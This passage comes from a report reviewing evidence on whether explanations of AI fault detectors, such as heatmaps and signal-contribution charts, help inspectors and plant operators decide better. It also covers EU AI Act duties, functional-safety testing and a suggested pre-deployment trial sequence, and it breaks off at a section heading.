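Highlights also helped overall in Müller's experiments, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Across all photos, errors fell from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second, and inspectors decided faster. They also dismissed false alarms faster without making more errors on them, since one look at the box was usually enough.

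In the second experiment, a correct box prevented 30.8 errors per hundred correctly flagged moulds, and a misplaced one caused 24.8. At those rates, boxes would do more harm than good on such moulds only if more than about 55% of them were misplaced. In the first experiment, the threshold was about 58%. Both thresholds are rough, because people would presumably learn to ignore boxes that were wrong so often, but the results suggest that highlights do not have to be perfect to be worth showing.

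Misplaced highlights were probably rarer at Siemens. The detector's heatmap and score both came from comparing the photo with faultless boards, so a region that lowered the score would tend to be highlighted. The detector was also right on 97.5% of photos. Workers had a reference photo and more time than Müller's participants, who could call up a picture of the intact mould only in the first experiment. Experience may also have mattered, although the Mechanical Turk results suggest it was not the main reason. Senoner and colleagues did not report separate results for heatmaps that marked the wrong place, so the same harm could be hidden in their averages.

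Other heatmaps can be much worse. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares heatmaps from four families of image model with the known locations of failed chips on 594 silicon wafers. A correlation of 0 would mean that the hottest areas were unrelated to the failures, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they always coincided. Three families averaged between 0.02 and 0.04, and the best reached 0.32. The heatmaps may still have described the models accurately, because the models may have relied on something other than the failed chips. But most of the heatmaps would have been almost useless to an inspector searching for the defect.

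Wrong explanations of correct advice may also affect later decisions. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) describes an online study of this problem in which 160 participants classified buildings by architectural style. Truss and colleagues summarise such research as showing that people infer flawed reasoning from the explanations and keep using it after the AI is gone. If that also happens in factories, a new inspector trained with poor heatmaps could learn to look for the wrong features.

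### Counting misleading explanations

In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) tried to count misleading explanations directly. Their detector, CONVAD, scores an image on visual concepts such as "hole" or "uneven tone" and bases its prediction mostly on those scores. Its explanation lists the concepts that mattered most, next to a heatmap. The researchers compared CONVAD with Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT, which use language models to describe what is wrong.

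In an online study, 32 participants gave 582 responses to product images. For each image, they judged whether the prediction looked correct and whether the explanation helped. Stropeni and colleagues counted a person as misled if they found the explanation at least partly helpful but accepted a false prediction or doubted a true one. This happened in 3.1% of responses for CONVAD, 11.7% for Anomaly-OV and 18.4% for AnomalyGPT.

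These percentages include responses in which the explanation did not help or the person was unsure. The gap is wider without them. When people found an explanation helpful and reached a verdict, they were wrong about 4% of the time with CONVAD, 16% with Anomaly-OV and 36% with AnomalyGPT. Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to these error rates, since participants called Anomaly-OV's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's (59.2% against 55.6%).

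The study is small. Each system received about 194 responses, so CONVAD's 3.1% is about six responses. Each system also explained its own predictions, so one that makes more mistakes has more opportunities to mislead, and nobody judged the same predictions without an explanation. The figures therefore compare three complete systems and cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, unlike the Siemens experiment, where the scores were identical.

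### Looking at the marked spot

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer easily, an account that fits much of this evidence. Suppose a program reports that a maze has a route to the exit. If the route is drawn in, a person can trace it in seconds instead of having to trust the program or solve the maze.

Fok and Weld applied this idea to 29 results from earlier studies. In five, people and AI together did better than either alone, and Fok and Weld judged that the explanation in all five let people verify the answer. Three others showed a similar gain, but people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining 21 showed no such gain, and Fok and Weld judged that none of their explanations allowed verification. They made these judgments after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker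 evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Experiments outside industry give the idea some further support. *You can only verify when you know the answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 200 people in which explanations based on input features reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* reports an experiment in which 501 people decided which mushrooms to pick. Showing them similar examples improved their decisions most, and explanations of all kinds seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification.

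Müller's participants went wrong when they treated an intact surface under the marked spot as proof that the part was sound. A gouge there proves that the part is defective, but an intact surface does not rule out a defect elsewhere.

Inspectors could learn to search the whole product when they see an empty box. Müller and colleagues suggest making users more aware that a correct prediction can come with a wrong explanation. They also consider that participants may have known a full search was safer but wanted to save effort. In that case, training would do little, and a plant might do better to hide highlights that are often misplaced.

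Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If a heatmap marks a real gouge, the inspector can reject the part whether or not the detector used the gouge. A faithful heatmap of a detector that relies on a shortcut might mark the background and lead the inspector to overrule a correct prediction. The same heatmap would be very useful to an engineer deciding whether to approve the detector, so the inspector and the engineer need different tests for a good explanation.

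A chart of signal contributions is harder to verify than a heatmap on a photo. The Siemens worker could compare the marked component with the reference photo and decide within about five seconds. An operator with a chart can open the trend and confirm that the top-ranked reading is unusual, but the detector has already reported that. To tell a worn bearing from a drifting thermometer, the operator still has to check a second instrument or walk to the machine.

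The difference is mainly in how hard the explanation is to check, and images are not always easier. When a contribution chart points to a leaking valve, a field operator can easily verify the leak on site. A heatmap over a scratch shows that the scratch is there, but not whether it is deep enough to reject the part. Müller and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that highlighting can change how serious an ambiguous flaw looks.

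A project listed by the DFG, the German research foundation, includes both kinds of explanation in a simulated chocolate factory. Highlights on product images explain how the algorithm detected and classified a fault, and a list of process parameters from the previous production step explains the algorithm's diagnosis. If Fok and Weld are right, the highlights should improve decisions more, unless participants also have a quick way to check the parameters.

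## Evidence from control rooms and maintenance decisions

The 7.7-point gain in accuracy that Senoner and colleagues measured at Siemens may not carry over to control-room operators, or to maintenance engineers deciding whether to open a pump, because a chart of signal contributions is harder to check than a highlighted spot on a photo. Most of the studies that use sensor data are small, and several do not measure decisions.

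| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in a working plant | Whether staff repair faults sooner and waste fewer inspections | Real faults are rare, and much else changes meanwhile |
| Simulator experiments with trained operators | Whether they respond better to known faults | They know it is an exercise and expect faults |
| Tasks with practitioners | How plant staff read and use a display | Small groups, often with nothing to compare against |
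| Tasks with students or lay people | The effect of the explanation alone | Participants lack knowledge of the plant |
| Opinions, such as the Boxberg ratings | What staff want or believe | People may act differently from what they say |

The order is only a rough guide, because a study's design matters as well as its participants. A session with experienced operators but no comparison display cannot show whether an explanation improved their decisions. An experiment in which students judge similar cases with and without the explanation can estimate its effect, although operators might respond differently.

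None of the studies below is a controlled trial in a working plant. Such a trial would be difficult because real alarms are rare. The detector in the earlier example raised about 109 alarms in 10,000 hours, of which 9.5 were real. If the plant added explanations to a random half of the alarms, each half would contain about five real ones. Suppose the explanations raised the share of real alarms that staff act on from 70% to 90%. The trial would need about 62 real alarms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. One machine would take about fifteen years to produce all 124, though 180 similar machines would take about a month.

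Someone would also have to find out which of the ignored alarms were real. Operators might apply what they learned from the explained alarms to the unexplained ones, which would make the explanations look less useful than they were. In a simulator, researchers can cause as many faults as they like and know the right response to each.

### Nuclear control-room simulators

The best simulator evidence concerns ordinary automation, not machine learning. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They tested "transparency", which in this field means showing on screen what an automatic system is doing, what it is for and what it affects.

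In two of their experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson made small automatic functions visible, such as controllers, protections and interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions hold). The results appeared to confirm that this helps crews perform better. In the other experiment, the automation took over the steps of operating procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity, but the benefit did not reappear. They advise caution in extending the principle from single components to software that acts as an agent.

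A fault detector fits neither case exactly, because it takes no action in the plant and its output can depend on hundreds of signals at once, unlike that of a component-level function. A display showing that an interlock is holding a valve shut gives the operator a fact about the plant that explains the valve's behaviour, whereas a display of how much each signal contributed to a detector's score describes the model's calculation. The experiments therefore support showing operators the state of particular equipment more strongly than showing them how a model reached its score.

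Research on AI diagnosis in nuclear plants has produced elaborate displays that nobody seems to have tested on operators yet. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a screen that shows the most likely abnormal event and, on request, the alternatives with a confidence level for each. It colours the contributing systems on a plant diagram, checks whether the conditions for entering the relevant procedure are met, and warns of faulty instruments. It also estimates the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically.

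Cho and Lee's screen covers most of what the Boxberg operators asked about and adds the time margin missing from those operators' dashboard. But Cho and Lee derived its contents from theories of how operators think and have yet to test the screen with operators on a plant simulator, so their claim that it reduces mental effort is still a prediction.

In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) tailor explanations to operators. They trained a neural network on simulator data to distinguish 15 abnormal events using 391 measurements and equipment states. It was 99.98% accurate on test data. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the network's output back through its layers and gives every input a relevance score. A separate model of how mass and energy flow through the plant then removes from the explanation any systems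 that do not fit the physical course of the event.

The three main systems in the raw explanation for a leaking steam-generator tube were the essential service water system, the steam generator and a feedwater heater. After filtering, the pressurizer replaced the service water system. The filter also removed the service water system from the explanation for a loss of condenser vacuum. Shin and colleagues count this as a success because operators would find that system confusing.

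The filtered explanation is easier to believe but less faithful. In all three case studies, it hid a system that the network had apparently relied on. An engineer approving the network would want to know why it uses service-water readings to recognise a steam-generator leak, because the answer may be a shortcut that exists only in the simulator. Operators could reasonably see the filtered version, provided the engineers see the unfiltered one. Shin and colleagues tested neither version on operators and recommend a usability evaluation.

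Other simulator experiments involve people but vary too much at once to isolate the effect of the explanation. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a suggestion box that gave the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, along with a short version of the procedure to follow. The other group worked through the on-screen procedures without it. If the group with the box does better, the reason could be the early warning, the shorter procedure or the stated cause. Isolating the effect of the stated cause would require a third group that gets the same warning and procedure without it.

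*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment in a similar simulated plant, with 92 participants in four groups of 23, one of which had AI support. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. Such experiments can help a plant decide whether to install an AI assistant, which is a separate question from whether the assistant should provide explanations.

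A study's participants can also be much less realistic than its setting. *Let people fail!* (2024) compares two ways for an AI agent to explain itself while teaching people to run a simplified nuclear plant. The researchers accepted only participants who knew nothing about the task, so that everything they learned would be new. This suits a study of learning, but such participants lack the knowledge that an operator would use to question an alarm.

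### Fourteen operators and a hidden forecast

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 practising control-room operators, eight from mining and six from pulp production. These appear to be the same 14 people who tended to misread "important" signals as causes when Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues interviewed them. The two papers should therefore count as evidence from one group.

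The operators used a dashboard that forecast a key process measurement and showed which sensors most influenced the forecast. Safety rules kept the sessions out of the control room, so each operator sat in another room with two researchers. For the main test, the researchers covered a new forecast with paper and left the explanations visible. They asked the operator to point to where the forecast would go and say how far it would rise or fall. The idea is that someone who understands what drives a model should be able to predict its output.

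Nine of the 13 operators predicted the process themselves from the sensors they normally watch. Only four used the explanations: 2 of 7 from delignification (removing lignin from wood pulp) and 2 of 6 from flotation (a way of separating minerals from ore). These four had also shown a better understanding of the explanations earlier in the session.

Those group sizes do not match the rest of the paper. The test has seven pulp operators and six from mining, 13 in total, but elsewhere the paper lists six from pulp and eight from mining, 14 in total. Swapped labels and one missing mining operator would account for the difference, but the paper does not mention either. In any case, four of 13 is 31%, and with so few people the share among similar operators could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 58%.

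This result may not mean that the explanations failed. The researchers asked operators to predict the model's forecast, whereas operators are used to predicting the process itself. When the model is right, both predictions have the same answer. For example, if the pulp's Kappa is about to rise from 30 to 33 and the model forecasts this correctly, an operator who ignores the explanations can still predict 33 from the usual trends. If the model wrongly forecasts a fall to 28, only someone who has understood the model is likely to predict that forecast.

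Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including a balanced mix of correct and incorrect forecasts in such tests. They report which strategy the operators used but not how accurate the operators' predictions were, so we cannot tell whether the four who used the explanations did better than the nine who did not.

The test did expose a flaw in the dashboard, which left out sensors that the operators normally take into account. All eight flotation operators had trouble finding the information they needed, but the researchers learned why only after several follow-up questions. No explanation of the model could have pointed to a signal the model did not receive. An operator who relies on one of the missing sensors has good reason to doubt a forecast made without it.

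The study has limited bearing on fault alarms because the model forecast a continuous measurement, nobody had to decide whether equipment was faulty, and no group worked without the explanations. It does call into question the assumption that operators will use an explanation because it is on the screen. Most of these operators went back to their own sensors even though they had the explanations in front of them and researchers were watching.

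### A maintenance decision with and without reasons

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, come closest to testing what people running a plant would want to know. They showed 24 chemical-engineering students in Toronto a fault classifier's output with and without reasons and scored their decisions. Ten of the students had worked in the process industry, for about two years on average.

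In each case, the participant judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. The decision aid gave its own estimate. Every display included a diagram of the system, graphs of the sensor readings and a table for converting readings into probabilities. Some displays added feature weights (signal contributions), some the if-then rules behind the estimate, and some both. Each participant judged 12 cases with each display, and the aid was wrong in two of the 12.

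The table uses odds ratios to compare each explanation with the plain display. The odds are the chance of a correct decision divided by the chance of an incorrect one, and a ratio above 1 means people did better with the explanation. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Feature weights | Rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the component correctly | 1.52 (0.99–2.34) | 0.96 (0.64–1.46) | 1.23 (0.80–1.90) |
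| Following a correct estimate | 1.61 (0.96–2.66) | 0.88 (0.55–1.42) | 1.19 (0.73–1.93) |
| Overruling a wrong estimate | 1.43 (0.60–3.36) | 1.30 (0.55–3.07) | 1.43 (0.60–3.36) |

(The table has 1.19 where the paper prints 0.17, which is the logarithm of the ratio.) Every range includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Trust, workload and response time did not change significantly either. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that disclosing a decision aid's reasoning does not necessarily affect performance.

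That wording is suitably careful, because the experiment could have missed a useful effect. If people judged 80% of components correctly with the plain display, an odds ratio of 1.52 would raise that to about 86%, a useful gain for many plants. The results on wrong estimates are even less precise, since each participant saw only two of them per display. If an explanation raised the share of wrong estimates that people overruled from 50% to 65%, the experiment would have had only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result. But with nine comparisons, it would not be surprising for one or two to fall just short of significance even if the explanations had no effect.

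The explanations also had little to add, because the Toronto students could work out the right answer without the aid. The researchers taught them all to read five sensor values, look up the probabilities in the table and average them, so they could check every estimate from the start. In the alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues, being able to check alarms against raw data was enough to reduce the cry-wolf effect. Maintenance staff rarely have a table that gives them the answer, so an explanation could help or mislead them more.

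The experiment's design also favoured the explanations. The researchers created the wrong estimates by making the aid use the wrong sensors in four cases and the wrong weights in four others. Feature weights should reveal such mistakes, yet showing them did not clearly help participants overrule the wrong estimates. The explanations were also simpler than real ones, because the researchers reduced the original model's 68 features and thousands of decision trees to five readings per component and calculated the weights from engineering rules.

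Rajabiyazdi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Adhikari and colleagues in which people performed worst when given explanatory information, whatever its kind or amount, but said they understood the system better. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* similarly cites evidence that explanations can make people more confident in an AI's output without making their judgments more accurate. A plant that surveys its staff after installing explanations could therefore get good ratings for a display that has made their decisions worse.

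### Three press operators and other maintenance studies

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) is the most recent and smallest comparison with people who do the job. It tested two interfaces on three experienced press-line operators at a car manufacturer or supplier. One interface showed only warnings and standard error codes, while the other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended action. The operators worked through four scenarios with each interface at a simulated control panel. The scenarios came from a month of data on a large hydraulic press, with 14 variables such as oil temperature, piston pressure and vibration.

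Apak recorded response time, decision accuracy, workload and trust, but gives no figures for any of them. Apak reports that operators worked harder to understand the plain warnings, that their trust in that interface varied more, and that they were more aware of the situation with the explanations. With three people and four scenarios, there were only 12 decisions per interface, so even complete figures would have settled little.

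The design has other problems. The same operators dealt with the same anomalies on both interfaces, and Apak does not say which interface they used first. They would probably find each anomaly easier to deal with the second time. The explainable interface also gave operators instructions, so a quicker or better decision might have had nothing to do with the stated cause. Apak fairly describes the study as exploratory and says that its differences are not statistically validated, but the conclusion that explainability should be a fundamental part of such systems goes well beyond these results.

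Operators on the press line were sceptical of outputs that did not fit the line's normal running, and even warnings that seemed correct could annoy them if they disrupted the work. This observation needs a better test. If this reaction is common, explaining the model would not remove the objection. A warning that arrives during a production run needs to show whether the repair can wait until the next tool change.

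Larger organisations have mostly asked maintenance experts for their views. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* describes user studies with experts from the American utility PSEG and others in the nuclear industry. These experts helped shape VIPER, software that lets people unfamiliar with machine learning ask about a diagnosis, its confidence level, the data behind it and the related work orders. Such consultation can reveal that a term is confusing or a screen is missing something. The project's stated aim was to build trust in AI, which is an improvement only if the diagnoses are reliable.

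*Trust in an Autonomous Agent for Predictive Maintenance* has participants accept or reject an algorithm's proposals to bring maintenance forward or postpone it. The researchers expected people to follow the advice more often when they knew how reliable the algorithm was, and less often when they knew what was at risk. Both kinds of information could lead to better decisions. If the predictions are right, a plant that judged the information by how often staff accepted the advice would discard the information about risk and keep only the information about reliability.

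### What reviews of other fields add

Research on transparency in other kinds of work is much more extensive and, on the whole, more encouraging. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments found that transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. People also understood the situation better and relied more on the automation. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that the meta-analysis found signs of overreliance when the model was wrong.

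Individual reviews and experiments had similar results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes studies in which people with more transparent displays accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. With a more transparent display, they used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. Telling them whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy, so the pulp and mining operators who ignored the panel on past precision may not have been unusual.

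Transparency in these studies can mean explaining a model, but also showing people the raw data behind a piece of advice, the automation's goals, or the likely result of following the advice. A large average effect across such different displays does not show what effect a chart of signal contributions would have in a plant. Some of the benefit could come from raw data, which a plant can provide without any explanation method.

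In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) examined tests of a popular design model called SAT. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the model's three levels: what the automation proposes, why it proposes it, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain that is. Even within this line of research, adding levels improved performance as predicted in some cases but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent.

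Skraaning and colleagues also found that interfaces supposedly built to the same level contained different information, which makes the results hard to compare. All the applications were military decision aids, and the report is older than some of the favourable studies. But inconsistent definitions are equally a problem in industrial work, where "explanation" can mean a bar chart, a rule or a recommended repair.

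Another reason they give for wanting explanations in a nuclear plant is that, after automation fails, the licence holder and the regulator have to understand how and why, so that it does not happen again. This reason applies even if explanations do not improve operators' decisions. A stored record of what a detector computed could help the investigation even if no operator looked at it. The record would have to represent the computation faithfully, even if a display for operators need not.

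Newer reviews of AI explanations are less favourable than the meta-analysis, though they focus more on trust than on performance. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, 20 of them on explainability. In several studies, explanations raised trust and reliance, particularly heatmaps in difficult visual tasks. In others, they slowed people down, increased mental effort or left trust unchanged. Showing several kinds of explanation at once was especially demanding, so dashboards designed to answer every question an operator might have may be hard to use.

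In 24 of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured trust only by asking people about it. The systems studied included a healthcare chatbot, a voicebot therapist and software that predicts students' results, and ten of the systems were conversational AI. The studies had an average of 246 participants each, while the pulp, mining and press-line studies had 17 working operators in total. General research on explanations therefore has many more participants, but it provides little evidence about people who know a particular machine and are responsible for what happens to it.

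The increased dependence in the meta-analysis is the least safe finding to apply to fault detectors, because its value depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose an explanation makes people follow 90% of an aid's advice instead of 80%, whether or not the advice is correct, and that overruling wrong advice always gives the right answer. With an aid that is right 83% of the time, like the one in Toronto, the share of correct decisions rises from 70% to 77%. With the detector whose alarms are right 8.7% of the time, the share falls from 25% to 17%.

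Following more of those alarms could still save money, as the earlier inspection costs showed, but a plant could achieve that with a standing instruction to check every alarm.

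## What should be shown before a detector goes live

Published experiments do not show that explanations reliably improve decisions in control rooms, so a plant has to test its detector with its own staff. A plant in the European Union may also have legal duties, which depend largely on what would happen if the detector failed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest technical rules in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires the provider (whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into use) to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of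 the tendency to rely on it too much, overrule it and stop the system.

Neither article requires a particular method, such as SHAP, or a separate explanation with every alarm. A provider might comply by showing how much each signal contributed to an alarm, or by supplying a simple display and good instructions. But a chart that operators mistake for a list of causes would be poor evidence that they can interpret the output. A plant that builds a detector for its own use counts as the provider and takes on these duties.

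No plant has to comply with these two articles yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as energy and water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products such as lifts and pressure equipment. Detectors on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear from the wording whether routine retraining would end the exemption.

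Any company that uses AI, high-risk or not, must already take measures to help its staff understand AI. Since the amendment, it does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. For a fault detector, a sensible measure would be to teach operators that the top-ranked signal may not be the cause of the fault.

### Which fault detectors count as high-risk

A fault detector is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that serves only non-safety aspects of performance, convenience or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

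The component must also belong to one of two areas: products that EU safety law already regulates and that need a third-party assessment before sale, or critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For critical infrastructure, *Recital 55* of the AI Act limits safety components to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property. A detector at a power station such as Boxberg could therefore fall into either area, while one at a paper mill would normally be high-risk only as part of a regulated product.

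The table gives examples from two European Commission advice pages on the Act, *Critical Infrastructure* and *High-risk AI in regulated products*.

| AI system | Safety component? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts maintenance needs of a gas pipeline | No | Independent safety systems keep working |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides |
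| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot and reports what it detects | No | It cannot intervene |
| Detects wear in parts of a regulated product | Yes | If failure of the worn part could hurt people or damage property |

The high-risk rules often won't apply to an advisory detector in critical infrastructure, but the boundary is unclear. The Commission excludes grid anomaly detection when a human operator checks the anomalies to "enrich the decision-making process". That use is hard to distinguish from supporting decisions about grid stability, which the rules cover. For regulated products, being advisory is a weaker argument for exemption, because detecting dangerous wear can itself be a safety function.

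The Commission argues that a wrong outage warning does not cause an outage. That argument covers false alarms but not missed faults, which matter more if operators depend on the detector. A plant that claims its detector is only an extra precaution should be able to show that staff still find faults without it, for example by switching it off during simulator exercises.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count missed detections as failures, along with false alarms, drift and late output. The danger has to be realistic for the product concerned, and it includes leaving equipment in an unsafe state. If an overheated mill bearing could ignite coal dust, a missed alarm would plainly matter. If the bearing could only stop production, the loss would be purely financial, which the guidelines exclude. But they include damage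 to property, so a bearing that wrecks the mill when it seizes is a harder case.

The European Commission published these guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, before the July amendment changed the definition. The amendment kept the test of purpose or consequences, so the reasoning remains useful, but a plant should check it against the amended Act and any final version of the guidelines.

### Machinery

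Machines have their own law, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. The July amendment stops Articles 13 and 14 from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Those additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

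EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace safety in Europe, concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. A buyer will still need to know whether the supplier sells the detector as a safety component and, if so, can ask for the safety assessment. A plant should not use a detector sold only as a maintenance aid as its only protection against a dangerous fault.

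### What safety engineers rely on

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers systems that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as automatic shutdowns. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, grades these systems by how rarely they may fail. A system that seldom has to act must fail fewer than one in ten of the times it is needed to meet the lowest grade, and fewer than one in a hundred to meet the next.

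Few plants could show by testing alone that a fault detector rarely misses faults. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one fault in ten, it would have to catch 29 independent faults in a row, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. For one in a hundred, it would have to catch 299. At the earlier example's rate of ten faults in 10,000 hours, one machine would take more than three years to produce 29 faults and about 34 years to produce 299. A good explanation of each alarm would not shorten the test, because it gives no information about the faults the detector missed.

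*ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), on functional safety and AI, discusses explainability as one of several properties that affect risk. It also covers using conventional safety functions to protect against failures of AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been developing a fuller specification, TS 22440. For nuclear plants, regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which relates the scrutiny an AI system needs to the consequences of its failure and to how independently it acts.

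*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and partner countries, lists a lack of explainability among the risks of using AI in industrial control systems. Its remedies include testing, keeping people responsible for decisions and making sure that the plant can fall back on a safe state if the AI fails. In this body of guidance, explanation supports the safety argument, but the argument depends mostly on testing and on limiting what a failure can do. Likewise, independent protection keeps the system in the Commission's pipeline example out of the high-risk rules.

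The protection has to be independent of the detector. Suppose the detector misses 5% of bearing faults and an automatic trip at 90 degrees fails one time in a hundred. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail on about one fault in 2,000. But if both use the same thermometer and it sticks at 71 degrees, neither will respond to a hot bearing. Before any trial, engineers should list the dangerous faults and confirm that a protection system with its own sensors covers each one.

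### A published workflow as a starting point

Faubel and colleagues designed a workflow for explainable industrial models that includes much of what a trial needs. Development starts with requirements and data collection. Domain experts then help train the model by correcting its data after seeing its outputs and explanations. Engineers validate the model statistically, and experts review its explanations before release. Once in use, the system explains its outputs, records them with the user's response, and uses the feedback to train improved versions.

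It makes sense to validate a detector before reviewing its explanations, because explaining one that does not work is of little use. The EXPLAIN Project likewise advises considering explainability once the AI performs well, and judging the quality of explanations separately from the model's performance.

Faubel and colleagues also want support for shadow runs, in which the detector runs on live data but nobody acts on its alarms, and for canary releases, which start with a small part of the operation. Their workflow has no separate test of whether explanations improve staff decisions. It was unfinished when they described it in 2023. The feedback component of their general version was a prototype that could not yet accept comments on explanations. An electronics manufacturer's version could correct labels and run image models, but lacked automatic retraining, alerts and data monitoring.

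The sequence below adds the missing test. Its pass criteria are suggestions, not requirements from any law, standard or published workflow. Plant staff should adjust them to the plant's own costs and hazards before seeing the test results.

| Step | What it can show | Suggested pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers review explanations of known faults | Whether the detector relies on sensible signals | In 16 of 20 cases, the top three signals include one that leads to the fault, and reviewers find no shortcut |
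| Shadow run | How many alarms staff would receive | Alarms stay within the number staff can investigate, including during start-ups and product changes |
| Staff judge right and wrong alarms | Whether explanations improve decisions | Fewer false alarms followed outweigh any extra real ones dismissed, with no extra dismissals of dangerous faults |
| Limited live trial | Whether alarms lead to timely action | Staff record an outcome for 95% of alarms, and checks of 60 dismissed alarms find at most one real fault |

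### Reviewing explanations of known faults

The engineers need about 20 past faults with confirmed causes, from equipment that the detector was not trained on. Some should be sensor faults, because operators will have to tell these from faults in the machine. Before they see the detector's explanation for each case, the engineers write down which signals they would check. Otherwise, they may see a plausible chart and believe they would have chosen the same signals.

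With 40 signals, three picked at random would include one particular signal 7.5% of the time, or in one or two cases out of 20. A result of 16 of the 20 is far better than chance, but the long-run rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

When an explanation points to the wrong place, the engineers have to find out why. A perturbation test can help show whether the explanation describes the detector accurately. If it does, the detector may be using a shortcut and need retraining. If it doesn't, the plant should change the explanation method. Engineers who treat both cases as "poor explanations" could improve the chart and still release a bad detector.

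A plant with only three recorded failures cannot run this review on its own data. It could use cases from similar machines or deliberately disturb the process, as researchers did at the distillation plant.

### The shadow run

A shadow run replaces the supplier's false-alarm figure with one measured at the plant. If the detector judges one hour at a time and raises false alarms in 1% of healthy hours, it will raise about seven in thirty days. At 0.1%, it would raise fewer than one on average, so a month is usually enough to tell the two rates apart.

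A detector that raises no false alarms in a month of healthy operation (720 hours) could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.4% of hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 healthy hours without a false alarm, or a little over four months. These figures assume that false alarms occur independently, but real ones tend to cluster around unusual conditions. The test run should therefore include at least one start-up, one shutdown and each common product or fuel, even if that takes longer.

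Somebody also has to find out which alarms were real. At the rates in the earlier example, one machine would produce about eight alarms in a month, probably no more than one of them real. Fifty similar machines would produce about 390 alarms, about 34 of them real, which is enough for a useful estimate of precision.

During the trial, nobody in the control room should see the detector's alarms, or their actions will affect the result. The plant can't knowingly leave people in danger to protect the trial, so one engineer should watch the alarms and have the authority to call the control room. The engineer should record every call so the analysis can treat those cases separately. Engineers can also replay recorded faults through the live data connection. This can reveal swapped sensors, wrong units or missing data, but it does not measure how many new faults the detector will catch.

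### Testing staff on right and wrong alarms

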